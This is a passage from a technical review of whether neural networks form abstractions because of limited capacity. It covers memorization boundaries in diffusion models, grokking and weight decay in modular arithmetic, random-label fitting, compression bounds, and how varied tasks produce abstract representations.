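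A denoiser that did its training task perfectly could therefore only copy. Marion and Wu (2026) point out in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that this is unlike classification, where a network can fit all its training data and still do well on new cases. Diffusion models that produce new images must fall short of the ideal denoiser in some useful way.

### An exact boundary for copying

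*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) studies denoisers whose errors come from having too little information. The model calculates each pixel separately from a restricted observation C of the noisy image, usually a square patch around that pixel. It uses the same weighted average as before, but the weights depend only on how well each training image matches the noisy one inside the patch. Different pixels can then draw on different training images, so the result may match none of them.

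Let X be an image from the same source as the training set. The boundary lies where

I(X;C) = ln N

If the observation carries more than ln N of information, the weights concentrate on a single training image and the model memorizes. If it carries less, the weights stay spread over many images, and the average is much the same whichever N images the training set contains, which Hunt and colleagues call generalization. The remaining uncertainty about which training image underlies the observation is ln N − I(X;C), or zero once the information exceeds ln N.

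The idea behind the proof is to count the training images that fit an observation by accident:

1. If an observation carries I nats about its source, an unrelated image fits it as well as the true source does with a probability of roughly e^(−I).
2. Among N images drawn independently, about N × e^(−I) therefore fit by accident.
3. If I is larger than ln N, this number is below one, so no crowd of accidental matches competes with the best-fitting image.
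4. If I is smaller than ln N, many images fit, and the model averages over them.

Fano's inequality, a standard theorem, gives half of the result, which is that nobody can reliably identify the source unless I is at least ln N. To find the exact boundary, Hunt and colleagues used the random energy model from physics. They gave each training image an energy, with lower energy for a better fit to the observation, and calculated how many images to expect at each energy. The proof also covers an observation whose true source isn't in the training set. In that case, past the boundary, the weights concentrate on the training image that fits best.

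For 50,000 images, the boundary is ln 50,000, about 10.8 nats or 15.6 bits. An observation that carries 8 bits of information leaves 7.6 bits of uncertainty, so the model averages over the equivalent of about 195 images. An observation that carries 16 bits is enough to identify a single image.

The size of patch that stays below 15.6 bits depends on the noise. Suppose the images are grey and their pixels vary independently, following a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Each pixel then carries ½ log₂(1 + 1/σ²) bits:

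| Noise variance σ² | Bits per pixel | Widest patch below the boundary | Bits in that patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.069 | 15 × 15 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 × 5 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.73 | 3 × 3 | 15.6 |

The table lists only patches with a pixel at their centre. To avoid copying, the model has to use smaller and smaller patches as the noise decreases, so it determines the broad layout first and the fine detail last. A denoiser that used a whole image of 32 × 32 such pixels would receive 512 bits of information at σ² = 1, and would need more than 2^512 training images to avoid memorizing. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a patch carries less information and can be wider.

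The result is exact only in the limit of very large training sets and high-dimensional observations. The error shrinks in proportion to ln(ln N)/ln N, where N is the number of training images. This ratio is still about 0.22 for 50,000 images, so the boundary should look blurred at realistic training set sizes.

This threshold compares different quantities from those in the capacity threshold claim. The quantity ln N is the information needed to identify one training image, and the images themselves contain far more. Doubling the training set raises the boundary by one bit, whereas a learner that had to store the images would need about twice the space. The model keeps every training image to calculate its weights, so storage is not the constraint. This is a limit on layer capacity because the scarce resource is information about the current noisy image.

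### Testing the boundary on photographs

Hunt and colleagues checked the formula on 5 × 5 pixel patches from images 32 pixels wide. Their training sets had 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 images, which put the boundary at 8, 10, 12 and 14 bits. As they lowered the noise, they measured how much a patch reduced the uncertainty about its source. On two artificial datasets, this reduction followed the theoretical mutual information almost up to the boundary, then levelled off.

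The test of the theory is whether the curve follows the mutual information until it levels off. The levelling off itself isn't evidence, since an observation can't remove more uncertainty than there was to begin with. Nobody can calculate the mutual information exactly for CIFAR-10 or for CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces, so Hunt and colleagues used an upper bound based on the variances and correlations of the pixels. The measurements stayed close to this bound or below it, which fits the theory but doesn't locate the boundary as precisely as the artificial data do.

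They also varied the patch width while holding the training set fixed, which is the kind of experiment that step CAUSE requires. At σ = 1, a model with patches 15 pixels wide restored a noisy training image perfectly but failed on a new one. A model with patches 5 pixels wide treated the two images alike but restored both poorly. A width of 7 pixels worked best on the new image. Restricting information therefore stops this model from copying, but restricting it more than necessary makes the restorations worse.

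A patch must also be wide enough to remove noise well, and larger images need wider patches. Hunt and colleagues estimate that the logarithm of the number of training images has to grow in proportion to the image's width raised to a power ε, which is typically between 0.1 and 0.3 for natural images. If 10,000 images are enough at a width of 32 pixels, a width of 1,024 would take about 450,000 images when ε = 0.1 and about 200 billion when ε = 0.3. Only the smaller number is practical, so the theory's answer for large images depends heavily on ε. Their own experiments, on small images, showed little sign of this growth.

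### Larger networks copy from larger training sets

A trained network's size affects when it stops copying its training images. For the thesis *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Bao Pham trained U-Nets, a common type of denoising network, in three widths on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of churches. Wider networks needed more training images before they began producing new images instead of copies. Pham attributes this to a limit on how much a network can memorize, similar to the storage capacity of language models.

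Near the changeover, the networks also produced what the thesis calls spurious samples, which are blends of stored images that match none of them but that the network generates repeatedly. In a simple example with training points on a circle, a model trained on two points reproduces those two. With nine, it also produces clusters where there was no training point, and with 1,000 it fills in the whole circle. Blends became more common around the changeover and then rarer as the training set grew. They are new images, but a mixture of two particular churches is not a general concept of a church.

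Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) measured the changeover on ImageNet in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*. They trained networks of four sizes, from 6.7 million to 83 million parameters, on between 10 and 100,000 images. For each combination of network size and number of images, they trained four networks on separate sets of images and estimated how much a generated image reveals about which network produced it. The source is easy to identify when the networks copy their training images, and hard to identify when they have all learned the same general pattern.

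In a simplified linear model that Pai and colleagues could solve exactly, memorization stops abruptly when the number of training examples reaches the number of dimensions in the data. In the real networks, the transition spanned more than a tenfold range of training-set sizes. Half of the generated images were copies when the training set was about a quarter of the critical size, and none were copies when it was just above the critical size. To explain the gradual transition, Pai and colleagues assume that some parts of the data are easier to memorize than others, so each part has its own threshold and the network as a whole changes gradually.

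The critical size grew roughly in proportion to the width of the network. Pai and colleagues used this pattern, measured only in the three smaller networks, to predict correctly that the largest network would not copy when trained on 250,000 images. They also predicted its FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real images, to within 15%.

Network size had a similar effect in *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026), a study of simulated astronomical data. As the training set doubled from 512 to 1,024 examples, the share of generated samples that were new rose from 34% to 100% for a smaller U-Net and from 17% to 84% for a larger one. But there is reason for caution about the training-set size at which such changeovers occur, because every network had the same training budget, so those with fewer examples saw each one many more times.

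### Copying takes time to learn

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, followed networks through training instead of comparing them only at the end. They trained a U-Net with 4 million parameters on small greyscale versions of the CelebA faces. It began to produce good images after about 100,000 training steps, however many faces were in the training set. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps per training image, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. Stopping training between these two points gives a network that produces good new faces, even if it has enough capacity to memorize the training images.

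Bonnaire and colleagues found that the time before copying grows in proportion to the number of training images, even when networks see each of their images equally often. They used the entire training set at every step, so that after a given number of steps every network had processed each of its images the same number of times. This rules out the explanation that networks with more images copy later because they see each image less often. They suggest that the delay comes from the shape of the ideal denoiser. When little noise is left, its output changes abruptly between one training image and the next, and networks tend to learn smooth functions long before jagged ones. Different training sets also have the smooth part of the denoiser in common.

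Doubling the network's width halved both the time it took to start producing good images and the time it took to start copying, so the ratio between the two stayed the same.

These measurements suggest another explanation for the effect of network size, which is that wider networks start copying sooner. Suppose training always stops after 3 million steps. By Bonnaire and colleagues' figures, a network with a width of 32 will by then have started copying from any training set of fewer than about 10,000 images, and one with a width of 64 from any set of fewer than about 20,000. The critical size doubles with the width, much as Pai and colleagues found, even though this calculation assumes no limit on storage.

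Bonnaire and colleagues expect that above some number of training images, which depends on the network, copying will never begin, because the network can't represent the ideal denoiser for so many images. In a simplified network that they analysed mathematically, this number equals the number of parameters. Limited capacity can therefore prevent copying, but the networks in these experiments generalised with training sets well below that size.

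Marion and Wu confirmed the main result on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 to 16,384 images and networks with 3 million to 201 million parameters. The time before memorization again grew in proportion to the training set, and larger networks memorized sooner. But the larger networks also produced better images before they began memorizing. More data also improved the images, but it delayed memorization. Marion and Wu conclude that a ratio of capacity to data can't explain both the timing of memorization and the quality of the images. If these networks generalised well because they lacked capacity, the smallest ones should have produced the best new images.

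### New images without new concepts

An image generator can stop copying its training data before it produces good images. Marion and Wu distinguish novelty, which means not copying, from fidelity, which means resembling real images. A generator that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty and no fidelity. Pai and colleagues observed a milder case in networks that had just stopped copying. The images were new but blurred, and FID got worse before it improved again with more data.

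Marion and Wu regard the absence of copying in large practical models as mostly explained, and think researchers should now ask what a network learns before it starts to copy. Hunt and colleagues' work provides part of an answer. They trained U-Nets and diffusion transformers on 10,000 images at a time. For each network they ran their patch model on the same images, starting from the same random noise. They chose the patch sizes by how well the patch model removed noise from held-out images, not by how well it matched the networks. The table gives the median r², the share of the variation in pixel values that the two outputs have in common:

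| Images | Transformer, 30 epochs | Transformer, 400 epochs | U-Net, 30 epochs | U-Net, 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.905 | 0.869 | 0.893 | 0.866 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.870 |
| MNIST | 0.899 | 0.812 | 0.847 | 0.800 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.929 | 0.916 |

Early in training, a formula with no learned weights predicts very well the individual images these networks generate. Networks trained on separate sets of 10,000 images also produced nearly the same image from the same noise, which they couldn't have done by copying.

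The formula, however, produces a mosaic of patches. Each pixel depends only on its surroundings, and when little noise is left those surroundings are tiny. Given photographs of cups and shoes, such a model could join the left half of a cup to the right half of a shoe. The result would be new and would hardly depend on which photographs were in the training set, so it would fall on the generalization side of the boundary. But a model can do this without representing anything that all cups share. Reusing pieces of images is a kind of generality, though a much weaker one than the step ABSTRACTION needs.

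The fall in r² is modest, but Hunt and colleagues say the images changed more visibly than such a small fall would imply. After 300 epochs, the transformers produced coherent images whose distant parts fit together, and networks trained on separate sets still produced similar images. The networks were therefore departing from the patch model without starting to copy their training data. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out other effects of a network's design and training. The limit on information explains the early mosaics, but the coherent objects appeared later, as the networks moved away from the patch model, which obeys that limit.

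## Networks that generalise although they could memorise everything

The step CAUSE fails if networks form general concepts while they still have room to memorise all their training data. Song and Ye's transformers did this with division modulo a prime, and researchers have reported similar results since 2016. Training favours simple solutions, but it can do so even when a network has plenty of capacity. The usual reply, that training keeps a network from using its full capacity and so makes it behave like a smaller one, is therefore only partly right.

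### Image classifiers that fit random labels

Statisticians traditionally explained generalization by limits on what a model can fit. If a model is too inflexible to fit most sets of labels, a good fit to the training data is unlikely to be luck. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that this explanation doesn't work for deep networks (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016). They trained image classifiers on the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. For the results below, they switched off the usual measures against overfitting (regularization), such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

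| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. All three networks also fitted the true labels perfectly. Since each network could fit either set of labels, a limit on what it could fit doesn't explain why it generalised from the true ones.

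The pattern was similar on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels. With true labels and no regularization, it classified 59.8% of new photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Regularization raised accuracy to 77.8%, so it improved generalization but wasn't necessary for it.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples, each described by d numbers. Their CIFAR-10 photographs had 2,352 numbers each after cropping, so 102,352 weights are enough to fit any labels for all 50,000 photographs.

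Fifty thousand random labels contain about 166,000 bits. The Inception network stored them at about 0.1 bits per parameter, well below the capacities that other researchers have measured, so it had more than enough capacity to memorize the true labels too.

A classifier only has to give the right answer for each photograph, which doesn't require storing the photograph. This matters because the capacity threshold claim could be defended by pointing out that the photographs contain over a billion bits before compression, far more than the network could hold.

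A network trained on random labels does more than memorise them. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that this training can help the network learn a new task afterwards, apparently because the network picks up properties of the images themselves. The training can also hinder learning the new task, because the later layers become too specialised.

### Generalization long after memorization

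Modular arithmetic provides a cleaner test, because a network has room to store the questions as well as the answers. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of operations such as division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, 1 ÷ 2 = 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 48 comes just before 49.

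In the best-known example, the network was trained on half of the 9,312 possible equations. It got nearly all of the training equations right within 1,000 steps, but showed little sign of having generalised until about 100,000 steps. It took close to a million steps to get nearly all of the other equations right.

Listing the 4,656 training equations in full takes about 92,000 bits. The network had about 400,000 parameters, which could hold some 314,000 bits even at 0.785 bits per parameter, the lowest of the earlier estimates. It also memorised the answers long before it generalised. EXCESS was therefore false, but the network still learned a general solution.

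*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* describes what such a solution looks like. The 2023 paper calls it the Fourier multiplication algorithm. For addition modulo 113, it works roughly as follows:

1. Turn each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, where k is a whole number, and represent the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. Multiply and combine the sines and cosines of a and b to get those of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v.
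3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is the correct answer.
4. Add up the scores for several values of k. With only k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so the difference is very small.

This algorithm is an abstraction in the sense used here. 113 pairs of numbers share each answer, and the algorithm keeps what those pairs have in common, their sum. It also works for pairs the network has never seen.

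Generalisation doesn't require the long delay. Power and colleagues found that with larger training sets, accuracy on training questions and accuracy on new ones rose closer together in time. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, eliminated the delay on arithmetic tasks and produced it on tasks with images, language and molecules. They attribute the delay to how training error and test error depend on the size of the weights. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in linear regression and Gaussian processes, so it isn't specific to neural networks.

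Not every network learns a rule. When Power and colleagues trained a network on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it did not generalize within the training budget, even with 95% of the table as training data. The network had the same capacity as before but only memorized the answers.

### Weight decay and a critical amount of data

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains the delayed switch from memorising to generalising as a competition between two mechanisms, or circuits, inside the network. One memorises the training answers and the other computes the general rule. The memorising circuit develops faster, so it dominates at first. But the general circuit can produce equally confident answers with a smaller weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Under weight decay, which penalises large weights, further training therefore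 strengthens the general circuit and weakens the memorising one.

The advantage depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit needs more weight norm for each new example, while a general circuit already handles new examples. Suppose memorising takes 0.02 units of norm per example and the general circuit takes 30 units in total, so that the two are equal at 1,500 examples. Weight decay favours memorising below this critical dataset size and the general circuit above it. Stronger weight decay penalises both circuits more but doesn't change which one needs less norm, so the critical size stays the same.

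Varma and colleagues tested the theory on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorize, needed a larger parameter norm as the dataset grew, while networks that used the general rule did not.

The theory also predicted two new effects. First, a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. Networks did this, and their accuracy on new questions fell sharply once the training set was below a critical size, which was almost the same for different strengths of weight decay. Second, near the critical size, the memorising and generalising circuits should be about equally strong, so a network might generalise only partly. At least six of 200 runs ended this way, including one with 83% accuracy on new questions.

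These results support a version of the step THRESHOLD, because adding data beyond a definite amount changes the solution that training favours. The change happens when one workable solution starts to need less weight norm than another, not when the data exceed the network's capacity. This is like the earlier example, where a plural rule saves more than it adds after 50 nouns.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete, because networks can also grok without weight decay, as in Power and colleagues' million-step example. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself favours efficient solutions, but more weakly than weight decay does, which would explain why grokking takes longer without weight decay.

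### Measuring the information in the weights

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured the complexity of a network's solution at each stage of training. Complexity here means how much information the weights actually hold, as distinct from capacity, which is how much they could hold. To estimate it, they replaced the weight matrices with simpler approximations, rounded the numbers and compressed the result with an ordinary file-compression program. They accepted a compressed version only if it changed the training loss by less than a set amount. The size of the smallest accepted file is an upper limit on the network's complexity.

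In regularised networks trained on modular arithmetic, complexity rose as they memorised the answers and fell as they learned the general rule. In networks without regularisation, complexity stayed high and the networks didn't generalise during the experiment. Compression therefore accompanied generalisation, as expected from the capacity threshold claim. But the number of weights was constant throughout, so a change in capacity can't explain the fall in complexity.

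The method also partly caused the fall in measured complexity. The regulariser added noise to the weights and directly penalised matrices that were hard to simplify, so it pushed networks towards solutions that score as simple on the researchers' measure. The comparison with unregularised networks is limited by the length of training, since Power and colleagues had to wait close to a million steps for generalisation.

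### How data and width affect the delay

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured how the time to generalization depends on the settings. The study covered addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97 with 384 combinations of task, network width, share of the table used for training, learning rate and weight decay. Of these runs, 356 finished, and 297 reached 95% accuracy on new questions within 150,000 steps. Kataria fitted this formula to those 297:

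T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64)

Here T is the number of steps before generalization, H is the width, D is the share of the table, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. Doubling the training data cut T by a factor of about four, and doubling the width cut it by a factor of about 1.2.

The effect of width is hard to reconcile with a capacity threshold. The widest networks had nearly ten times as many parameters as the narrowest, and doubling the width made generalization come slightly sooner. If the timing depended only on the ratio of data to parameters, it should have come about ten times later, given the measured effect of data.

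The exact exponents are less certain. Kataria tested only three widths, and the standard error for the width exponent is 0.10. The formula leaves 27% of the variation unexplained, and the exponents may differ for transformers or language tasks. Kataria ran most combinations only once. In ten that were repeated five times, the time typically varied by about 8%, but in one of them it varied by 68%.

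Kataria also conjectures that weight decay has a critical strength of about 1.0, below which networks tend to remain stuck in memorisation. At a strength of 0.1, fewer than 60% generalised, compared with nearly all at 1.0 or above. But training stopped at 150,000 steps, so it's unclear whether the rest would never have generalised or only needed more steps. Power and colleagues' million-step example, which had no weight decay, suggests that at least some of them needed more steps.

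### Effective capacity

Defenders of the capacity threshold claim usually argue that the number of weights overstates what a network can learn. Its effective capacity depends on the solutions that training can reach, which may be far fewer than the weights could express. A huge network might therefore behave like a small one, reaching its effective capacity long before the limit set by its weights.

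Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that the networks' effective capacity was large too, because the same training procedure fitted random labels almost perfectly. It would have failed to do so if it could reach only a small set of solutions.

A better version treats effective capacity as a soft budget. Training can reach complicated solutions, but it settles on one only if the data require it. True labels have a simple explanation, so the network uses little of its capacity, while random labels make it use more. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Wilson (2025) argues that a flexible model, a loss that requires it to fit the data, and a bias towards simple solutions are enough to reproduce this behaviour. Wilson describes the bias in neural networks as a preference for low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program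 that produces a given result.

Weight decay is one source of such a bias, and gradient descent is another. Suppose a model has to find two weights that add up to 2. It could use 2 and 0, or 5 and −3. Gradient descent that starts from zero changes both weights equally and stops at 1 and 1, which has the smallest norm of all the solutions. Zhang and colleagues showed that gradient descent from zero also finds the smallest-norm solution for any linear model with more weights than examples. Nothing limits the size of the weights, so if they had to add up to 2,000, gradient descent would find 1,000 and 1,000.

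A solution with a smaller norm doesn't always generalise better. Zhang and colleagues fitted a kernel model, a kind of linear model, to handwritten digits and got a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they applied a standard filter to the images before fitting, the norm rose to 390 but the test error fell to 0.6%. They concluded that the norm explains only a small part of generalisation.

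### Whether a short description guarantees generalization

The soft-budget reply has some mathematical support. DeMoss and colleagues quote a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ:

error on new cases ≤ training error + √[(K + 2 log K + log(1/δ)) / 2n]

K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the trained network and n is the number of training examples; the number of weights doesn't appear in the bound. Suppose a network fits the true labels of 50,000 photographs perfectly and compresses to 4,000 bits. With δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees an error of no more than about 20%. If the same network is trained to fit random labels instead, K is at least about 166,000 bits and the bound exceeds 100%. The bound can therefore differ between two trained networks with the same capacity.

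PAC-Bayes bounds generalise this idea. They compare a distribution P over possible weights, chosen before training, with a distribution Q that describes the weights after training. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, D[Q‖P]. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that learning may adapt to the data, but more adaptation makes the bound looser. These bounds have given useful guarantees for networks trained on handwritten digits, but DeMoss and colleagues' networks were too complex for one. With about 2,550 training examples, as in their addition task, a network would have to compress to less than about 640 bytes to get a guarantee.

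The bounds don't explain why a simple solution should exist. A solution that is short in one description language may be long in another. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that PAC-Bayes bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data also have short descriptions under the chosen distribution. Researchers who obtained tight bounds justified this by appealing to the structure of real datasets. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the learner's inductive bias matches the data, and capacity alone, whether large or small, doesn't ensure that.

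Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, tried to measure the complexity of trained networks without compressing their weights. They divided the training data into blocks and used a network trained on the earlier blocks to predict the labels in the next. The total number of bits needed for all these predictions, minus the bits the final network needs for the same labels, is the regret:

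R = L_preq − L̂

If 15,000 labels in ten classes are random, no network can predict the next block better than chance, so encoding the labels block by block takes about 50,000 bits. Encoding them with a final network that has memorized them takes almost none. The regret is the difference between these two code lengths, so it is also about 50,000 bits. True labels become more predictable as training continues, so their regret is smaller.

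Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test loss had a correlation of 0.92 with regret, but only 0.25 with an estimate of the information in the weights. Across 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the correlation with regret was again above 0.9.

This is weaker evidence for compression than it looks, because regret already includes a test of generalization. Each network predicts labels it hasn't yet seen, so regret per example is an average loss on new data minus the final training loss. The generalization gap is the final loss on new data minus the same training loss. Quantities this similar should be closely correlated whether or not compression causes generalization.

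Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test error from regret, but it always allows a test error of 100%. Their proof has to include the bits needed to specify which examples were in the training set, and that many bits could also specify a classifier that is right on every training example and wrong on every test example. Their version for training methods with random steps also allows a test error of 100% when the network makes no training errors.

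### A capacity limit or a preference for simplicity

Zhang and colleagues note that weight decay is equivalent to a hard limit on the norm of the weights. This equivalence is the best argument for treating regularization as a form of limited capacity. But the limit isn't a capacity in the sense of the capacity threshold claim, because it grows when fitting the data requires it. In the earlier example, where memorizing takes 0.02 units per example and the rule takes 30, the equivalent limit is 10 units for 500 examples, 20 for 1,000, and 30 for 1,500 or more. For 5,000 random answers, which have no rule, it is 100.

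Simplicity also differs from low capacity in principle, because simplicity is a property of a single model and capacity is a property of a whole set of possible models. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a small set can consist entirely of complicated models. The set of curves sin(αx) has only one adjustable number, α, but its capacity is infinite by the standard statistical measure.

Several experiments help separate the two explanations:

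| Change | Expected if a capacity limit causes generalization | Expected if a preference for simplicity causes it | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters, same data | Generalization comes later or not at all | Little change | It came slightly sooner |
| Random labels instead of true ones | The network can't fit them | The network memorizes them | Networks memorized them |
| Heavier penalty on the weights | The switch needs less data | The switch needs the same amount of data | It needed the same amount |

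The last row is based on the assumption that a heavier penalty acts like a smaller capacity, as the soft-budget reply implies. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed, which seems to contradict that row. But they stopped training after a fixed number of steps, so weight decay may have helped by speeding up the change from memorising to generalising. Varma and colleagues instead measured the solution that networks eventually reached.

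The soft-budget reply therefore replaces the cause given in the capacity threshold claim rather than defending it. It keeps the idea that good solutions are often compressed, but compression no longer requires more data than the network can memorise, because any solution more complicated than necessary could count as over budget, however much room the network has.

Hard limits on capacity may still affect large language models, which train on far more text than they can store. Experiments on these small networks can't test this, because the networks could memorise all their training data. But training presumably favours simple solutions in large models too, which could also explain the abstractions they form.

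A more direct test would repeat Varma and colleagues' experiment with networks of several widths. Each network would first learn the rule from the full table, then continue training on smaller and smaller parts of it. If limited capacity keeps the rule in place, a network with twice as many parameters should return to memorizing at about twice as many examples. If a preference for simplicity keeps it in place, that number should depend on how much weight norm each solution needs, and adding parameters should matter only if it changes how the two norms compare.

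## Variety of data and tasks as the cause of abstraction

A preference for simple solutions leads to a general rule only if the rule is simpler than the alternatives, and that depends on the data. For example, separating a cup from its lighting doesn't help a network trained on cups under a single lamp, but it does help one trained on cups under hundreds of lamps, even if that network has plenty of storage. On this view, variety in the data or tasks causes abstraction, and the step CAUSE, the claim that an excess of information causes it, is wrong. This is hard to test because more varied data usually also contain more information to store.

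### Several tasks on the same inputs

In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) varied the number of tasks while keeping the inputs the same. Each input depended on five hidden variables, as a berry's appearance depends on its colour and shape. One network scrambled these variables into a code that kept their information but failed the cross-condition test. A second network received this code and learned several yes-or-no tasks at once, each of which divided the space of hidden variables in two with a random flat boundary.

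After training on one or two tasks, the layer before the output represented little besides the answers, and decoders recovered the hidden variables poorly. After eight tasks, a classifier trained on half of the space was more than 90% correct on the other half. After nine, a linear decoder also predicted the variables' values in the other half, with an r² above 0.8. A network trained on ten tasks could learn a new one from a few examples almost as well as if it had received the hidden variables directly.

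The layers that discarded the most information were therefore the least abstract. The result also held when every layer was as wide as the input, so it didn't require a narrow layer.

Johnston and Fusi explain this by the number of dimensions the answers need. Ten tasks of this kind produce ten answers per input, but the values of five hidden variables determine all ten. Training strengthens a part of the layer's activity that has about min(P, D) dimensions, where P is the number of tasks and D is the number of hidden variables. Once P reaches D, that part can represent all the variables.

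The tasks also have to be related. In another version, Johnston and Fusi cut the space into a grid and assigned each cell to "yes" or "no" at random. A network trained on fifteen of these tasks didn't form an abstract representation, although it had to give as many answers per input as with fifteen ordinary tasks. Adding more than 45 grid tasks to fifteen ordinary ones weakened the abstraction only moderately.

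### Learning which features are interchangeable

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, calculated how many examples a network needs before it treats different details as equivalent. Their artificial data, the random hierarchy model, resemble a picture built from parts. A class produces high-level features such as a face, these produce smaller features such as eyes, and so on down to edges. At every level, each feature has m interchangeable versions, which they call synonyms. With L levels and n_c classes, deep networks learn the task from about

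P* = n_c × m^L

examples. With eight classes, eight synonyms, three levels and two parts per feature, this is 4,096 examples out of 16.8 million possible inputs. At about the same number, the inner layers stop responding to the exchange of one synonym for another. Two-layer networks needed a substantial share of all possible inputs.

The formula comes from comparing a signal with noise. Within each class, synonyms occur equally often, while other groups of features usually don't, so a learner can find synonyms by counting. The signal is the difference in frequency between features that aren't synonyms, which has a relative size of about √(mv/m^L) if each level has v features. The noise is random sampling error, which has a relative size of about √(n_c mv/P) with P training examples. The two are equal when P = n_c × m^L.

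This threshold doesn't depend on the network's capacity. Cagnetta and colleagues made their networks wide enough to fit all the training data, and extra width didn't improve accuracy on new inputs. The abstraction appeared when the data contained enough evidence for it.

Variety isn't enough without evidence of which groups of low-level features are synonyms. In a version of the task where every group was equally common in all classes, the synonyms still existed, but counting no longer revealed them. Deep networks then did little better than guessing in most cases, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs.

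### Absolute abstraction

In *Absolute abstraction* (2024, revised March 2026), Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues argue that a network needs broad data as well as many layers to form abstractions. Each deeper layer can drop some detail, but in their model, repeatedly dropping detail without adding anything leaves either a single state for every input or pure noise. Broader data add new large-scale distinctions. For example, a zoologist who knows the animals of one continent and then discovers a second continent needs new broad categories and may have to give up some fine ones.

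They describe this process with renormalisation, a method physicists use to find which properties of a system survive as one zooms out. A representation here is a probability distribution over n yes-or-no features, ordered from the broadest to the most detailed. One step of zooming out works as follows:

1. Add a new broadest feature that is present half the time and independent of the others.
2. Move some probability to the state with no features, until the code again uses as many bits on average as before.
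3. Remove the most detailed feature.

Repeating these steps leads to the same distribution from any starting point. That distribution describes the n broadest features of an infinitely detailed Hierarchical Feature Model, in which a state s has probability

h(s) = e^(−g·m(s)) / Z

Here m(s) is the position of the most detailed feature present, g controls how quickly states become rarer as detail increases, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If e^g = 4, a state becomes four times rarer with each extra level of detail. Orientale Caputo and colleagues measure how abstract a representation is by how close it is to this universal distribution.

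They also justify the model with a quantity called relevance, which is unrelated to the relevance variable of the information bottleneck. A state with probability p(s) takes −log₂ p(s) bits to encode, and relevance is the entropy of this number of bits. If four states have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, they take 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the relevance is 1.5 bits. If all four are equally likely, each takes 2 bits and the relevance is zero. The argument for high relevance is that states with very different code lengths are easy to tell apart from their statistics alone.

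Both measures depend only on how common the states are, not on what they represent. The four 2-bit codes for the sixteen images all have a relevance of zero, although one of them identifies the object and another identifies nothing useful. Closeness to the universal distribution therefore can't replace a test on new cases.

In the experiments, autoencoders with 12 yes-or-no variables in their narrowest layer trained on increasingly broad sets of images: the digit 2 alone, shifted and rotated 2s, all ten digits, digits and letters, and finally digits, letters and clothing. Their codes came closer to the universal distribution as the data became broader and the networks deeper. In six-layer networks trained on the broadest data, the ten most common states were the ten the theory predicts. The match is partly a result of fitting, because the researchers chose the order of the variables, and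 which value of each counts as "present", to make the match as close as possible.

Deep belief networks, an older type of layered generative network, gave a less regular result. As the data broadened at a fixed depth, their codes first approached the universal distribution and then moved away from it. One broadening step replaced 60,000 altered images of the digit 2 with 60,000 images of all ten digits, which increased variety without adding images. But each network started from the weights learned on the narrower data, so the networks with broader data had also trained for longer.

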